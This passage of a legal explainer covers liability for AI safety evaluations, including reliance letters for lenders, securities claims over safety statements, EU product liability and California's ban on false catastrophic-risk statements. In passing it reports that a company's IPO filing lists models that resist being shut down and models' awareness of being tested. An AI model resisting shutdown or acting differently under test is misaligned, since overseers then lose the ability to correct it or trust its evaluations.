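| Nothing about any loan | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| The lab would use the report to get a $50 million bank loan | Probably no duty | Duty to the bank that lends | Possibly a duty |
| The bank's name and purpose, and it answered the bank's questions | Duty | Duty | Duty |

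In our example the evaluator knew nothing about the loan, so the bank loses everywhere. Even in the bottom row, a clear disclaimer might defeat the claim, though an English court could ask whether the disclaimer was reasonable. British auditors now routinely add one, after a Scottish court refused in 2002 to dismiss a bank's claim against auditors who had not included one.

### Reliance letters

A lender can avoid most of this uncertainty by asking for a reliance letter, in which the author of a report lets a named outsider rely on it, usually within limits. Banks that lend on land often ask for one. The borrower has already paid an environmental consultant to look for buried tanks and spilled solvents, and the report is for the borrower's use only. The process usually runs like this:

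1. The borrower asks the consultant to extend the report to the bank, often for a small fee.
2. The consultant checks the report's age. Under American federal rules, a land buyer who wants protection from liability for old pollution needs key parts of the investigation to be less than 180 days old at purchase.
3. The consultant signs a letter that names the bank and identifies the report and the property.
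4. The bank accepts the limits in the consultant's original contract, including any cap on liability. The borrower and the bank often share a single cap.
5. If the bank expects to sell the loan, it asks for the right to pass the letter on.

Accountants are more cautious. A bidder who wants to see an auditor's working papers typically has to sign a letter agreeing not to rely on them. But when a company sells shares, its accountants send the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, a "comfort letter" listing their checks and stating that nothing they saw suggested a problem. They usually update it at closing. Under American auditing standards, they cannot give this assurance about recent changes if 135 days or more have passed since their last audit or review.

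An AI evaluator could combine the two practices in a letter like this:

> The Bank may rely on the Evaluator's report of October 5, 2026 in deciding whether to make the loan described in Annex A. The Evaluator has confirmed that the version of Model 4.2 now in service has the same fingerprint as the version it tested. The report covers only the 500 requests and the Safeguards described in it. The Bank may not rely on it for any decision made more than 90 days after the date of this letter, or after the Company changes Model 4.2 or the Safeguards. The Evaluator's total liability to the Company and the Bank together is $2 million.

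With this letter, the bank would have a claim in New York and England as well as in the states that follow section 552. It would still have to prove that the evaluator was careless and that the carelessness caused its loss. The cap is only a tenth of the bank's $20 million loss, so the confirmation of the fingerprint may be worth more than the money, because the bank learns before lending whether the lab still uses the model that the evaluator tested. The evaluator can check the fingerprint in minutes, but the Safeguards are harder to confirm because the lab may adjust its filters every week. The evaluator might have to rely on the lab's word about them, and the letter should then disclose this.

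If the bank pays out the loan in instalments, it needs a new letter before each one, and the evaluator may need to repeat the test, which would make the letters expensive. If 5% of an evaluator's reports contained an error that led to a full $2 million claim, claims would cost an average of $100,000 per letter before legal fees.

### How evaluators limit the use of their work

At present a bank may not even be able to see an evaluator's report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessors generally work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and that some developers do not even disclose who the assessors are. METR noted in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Evaluators also limit what outsiders can conclude from a report by describing what they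 did not check, as METR and Redwood Research did with OpenAI's repairs.

Brundage and colleagues propose a more regular system. The developer's board and relevant executives would get the auditor's full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. Each report would state one of four levels of assurance, and the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Conclusions would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true, much as the reliance letter above does. Brundage and colleagues say investors and insurers need reliable ways to check safety claims, but they do not propose giving them the full report, so a lender that wants it would have to bargain for it.

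The paper also says that if outsiders can sue auditors, who usually have far less money than developers, auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an independent check is worth most. It suggests legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warns against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable. Some of its authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo, which would benefit from such protection. The point about refusals still seems right, and a shared cap such as the $2 million above addresses it without a new law.

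### Who may rely on the new audits

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised to set up an in-house safety team and appoint an outside auditor for their models by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, 2027. These dates implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement signed in September. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*.

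Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the auditor will assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work properly, and will report to the board committee. Neither account mentions publishing the results or letting outsiders rely on them. The company and its board can therefore rely on the audit, but the Accord gives lenders, investors and customers no right to do so. They would need a right under the auditor's contract, a reliance letter or, in some states, proof that the auditor knew its report would go to lenders for a particular loan. An auditor can largely prevent claims based on that knowledge by marking its report for the board's use only.

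A lender can get some benefit from an audit without the auditor's cooperation by asking the company to warrant something like this: "The Company has given the Lender a complete copy of every report by its external auditor, and has corrected every fault that the auditor rated serious." If the company hid a bad report, that statement would be false.

State laws go further on audits, but not clearly on reliance. An Illinois law signed on July 6, 2026 requires leading developers to undergo annual outside audits of whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with an undemanding framework could pass, so a lender should read the framework before relying on the audit.

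California's new law SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for independent assessors from January 1, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A companion law creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. Under the version of SB 813 lawmakers considered in July, an auditor could lose its registration over material misrepresentations in its reports, according to the California State Assembly. That threat should make auditors more careful, but it would not compensate a bank. The same version provided that the state was not endorsing any AI system and that failing to meet one of the new standards would not by itself create liability.

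### An investor in the buyer

Suppose the example lab's buyer is a listed technology group. Soon after the sale, it issues new shares, and its prospectus repeats the claim in the lab's model report that Model 4.2 refused every dangerous request in testing. Investors then learn that the claim was false, and the shares fall.

In the United States, an investor can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 over a registration statement, which the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and which has the prospectus as its main part. The investor must show that, when the statement took effect, it misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. The investor does not have to prove that the group knew about the bad tests, and usually need not have read the prospectus. The company has almost no defence, but its directors and underwriters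 can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably.

No clause in the sale contract can block this claim. A clause can at most help the group recover its own losses from the sellers. The group should therefore ask the sellers to warrant every safety statement it expects to repeat to investors, or leave the statement out of the prospectus.

A sale contract can mislead investors if the group files it publicly. When Lockheed Martin agreed to buy the defence contractor Titan, Titan stated in the merger agreement that, to its knowledge, it had not broken American law on foreign bribery. The agreement went into a public filing, and Titan later admitted bribery. In a 2005 report on the case, the SEC warned that investors may treat such statements as disclosures to them, even though only the parties can enforce them. Companies now commonly add a note that the statements divide risk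 between the parties and are subject to schedules that the public cannot see. The note may not protect a company that knows of important facts that contradict the statement. A group that files "no Safety Incident has occurred, except as listed in Schedule 3.14" should consider whether investors need to know what is on the list.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's recent share sale gives an idea of what section 11 covers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, states that the information is incomplete and may change, and that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

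Damages under section 11 are limited by the offer price. An investor who bought at the first day's opening price of $111.50 and later sold at $60 would lose $51.50 a share but could claim no more than $23. Total damages could not exceed the $81.3 billion that investors paid in the offering.

People who bought on the stock exchange may also have trouble suing under section 11, because the US Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that investors must own shares issued under the registration statement they are challenging. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If those shares mixed with the newly issued ones, a later buyer might be unable to prove that its shares were among the new ones.

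Most of Anthropic's statements to investors about safety are warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks include models that resist being shut down and lawsuits over harm the models cause. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quote an earlier draft in which Anthropic called its models' possible awareness of tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An investor who received these warnings would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had promised safe models.

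But a warning can itself mislead if the event it warns of has already happened. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue Google's parent company for allegedly continuing to refer them to old warnings about security risks after it had found a serious flaw in its Google+ social network. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned that its safeguards might be "inadvertently disabled". If a company gave this warning knowing that an engineer had left an important monitor off for a month, investors could argue that "might" was misleading.

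thezvi, a commentator on AI, argues that Anthropic's filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". That is mainly a complaint about emphasis, and investors would need to identify a false fact or a misleading omission.

Statements outside the registration statement fall under the general ban on securities fraud. Investors suing under it would have to prove that the speaker knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, for example, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors suing over a promise like this about the future would probably have to show that the speaker did not mean it.

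An evaluator can also become liable under section 11. A company that includes an evaluator's conclusion in its registration statement as an expert's opinion needs the evaluator's written consent. An evaluator that consents is liable for that part unless, after a reasonable investigation, it had reasonable grounds to believe that part was true. The evaluator with the faulty software should refuse consent, or at least charge far more than for a reliance letter, because the $2 million cap would not bind investors.

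### An injured member of the public

The technician in the insurance example followed Model 4.2's bad advice about a chemical process, suffered burns and claimed $30 million. Suppose the advice came through an app that an engineering firm had built on the model. The technician has no contract with the lab and did not agree to the lab's contract with the firm, so that contract cannot take away the technician's claim.

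Anthropic's commercial terms show what such a contract might contain. They limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and extend the limit to strict product liability as far as the law allows. Anthropic defends customers against claims that its service infringed intellectual property, but makes no similar promise for injuries. Customers must defend Anthropic against claims arising from breaches of its usage policy. If the lab used the same terms and the firm paid $200,000 a year, the firm could recover at most $200,000 from the lab for what it had to pay the technician. That limit would not reduce the technician's own claim against the lab.

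Even if the firm had instead promised to pay every injury claim, the technician could still sue the lab. If the lab were liable for the full $30 million, it would have to pay and then ask the firm for the money. If the firm had only $4 million, the lab would bear the other $26 million.

In the United States, the technician could claim that the lab was negligent or that the model was a defective product. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas its characters expressed. Claims about bad advice don't clearly fit either category.

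The technician might also sue the evaluator. Courts are more willing to hold careless inspectors liable for physical injury than for financial loss. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt in a crash. A few years earlier, the House of Lords had found that a ship inspector owed no such duty to the owners of lost cargo. An evaluator that only reports a score is less likely to be liable than one whose approval a lab needs before releasing a model. A disclaimer in the report might not protect either evaluator against the technician, who never saw it.

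### The EU's new product liability rules

From December 9, 2026, the technician would have an easier claim in the European Union. The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after that date, and its definition of a product includes software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them harm, but not that anyone was careless. Companies cannot claim under the directive, which covers death, injury and certain damage to individuals' property and data.

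The directive forbids clauses that limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. The companies can still divide the cost among themselves, and a manufacturer may agree not to pursue a very small software supplier. If the buyer puts its own brand on Model 4.2, the buyer counts as the manufacturer and the technician can sue it directly. Injured people normally have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, so the buyer has good reason to make its claims against the sellers last longer than the usual 12 or 15 months.

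Several other rules matter to an AI lab:

- A court may order the lab to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the lab refuses.
- A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.
- The lab is not excused merely because somebody else's act contributed to the harm. A victim could use this rule if a criminal had got past the model's safeguards, but would still have to show that the safeguards were defective.
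- A manufacturer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The example lab could not use this defence for a weakness that its own tests had found.

The lab's best argument may be that information, rather than a product, hurt the technician. The directive's introduction excludes information from the definition of a product, and in 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper with harmful health advice was not a defective product. The technician would answer that the defect lay in the software that produced the advice. Courts have not yet decided this question for AI models.

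Model 4.2 went on the market before the new rules' start date of December 9, so the old rules apply to it. But a substantially modified product can count as a new one, so retraining the model could bring it under the new rules.

The lab's public safety statements may strengthen the technician's case. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the manufacturer presented it. A website that promises reliable chemical advice raises that expectation, while a warning to check the answers lowers it. Anthropic requires its business customers to pass such a warning on to their users.

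### A public authority

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, the source of the "critical safety incident" definition, also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, according to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not make such statements about whether they follow their published safety frameworks.

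The ban exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The example lab's founder knew that the model had complied with 140 of 1,000 requests and still approved the claim that it refused them all, so the exception would not apply. A founder who sincerely believed the report without ever asking for a list of tests would have acted in good faith, but the statement might not have been reasonable.

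The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million in the same round of amendments that added the good-faith exception. Anthropic took in about $1 million in revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the publicity would probably hurt the largest developers more than the fine. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a lab with $300 million of revenue that trains a frontier model is subject to the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but not to this penalty.

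The law took effect on January 1, 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) described it in November as still at an early stage of implementation, with open questions such as how much detail developers must put in their frameworks. The law has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

The ban's wording does not limit it to public statements. A false safety representation in a sale contract or a loan agreement could therefore break the law as well as the contract, though no court seems to have ruled on this. The buyer or the bank could not sue under the statute, but it can write the same duty into its contract:

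> Every statement that the Company has published since January 1, 2026 about catastrophic risk from its models was true in all material respects when made.

This gives the buyer its own claim and omits the good-faith exception. The contract can also make the sellers reimburse the buyer for penalties over old statements, although a court may refuse to enforce such a promise when the wrongdoing was deliberate. The contract cannot stop the state from suing. A confidentiality clause will not keep the safety file from the state either, because the Attorney General can demand documents in an investigation and these clauses usually allow disclosure that the law requires. If a lab lists failed tests in a private schedule while its website claims a perfect score, the state can use the schedule as evidence against it.

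Authorities can also act under older consumer protection laws that do not mention AI. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, the tool was only 53% accurate in independent tests on general writing, because the company had trained the underlying model to judge only academic writing. The order imposed no fine, but it barred Workado from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence and required it to keep that evidence, notify customers and report on its compliance. A lab would be making the same mistake if it tested its model on one kind of request and advertised the score for every kind.
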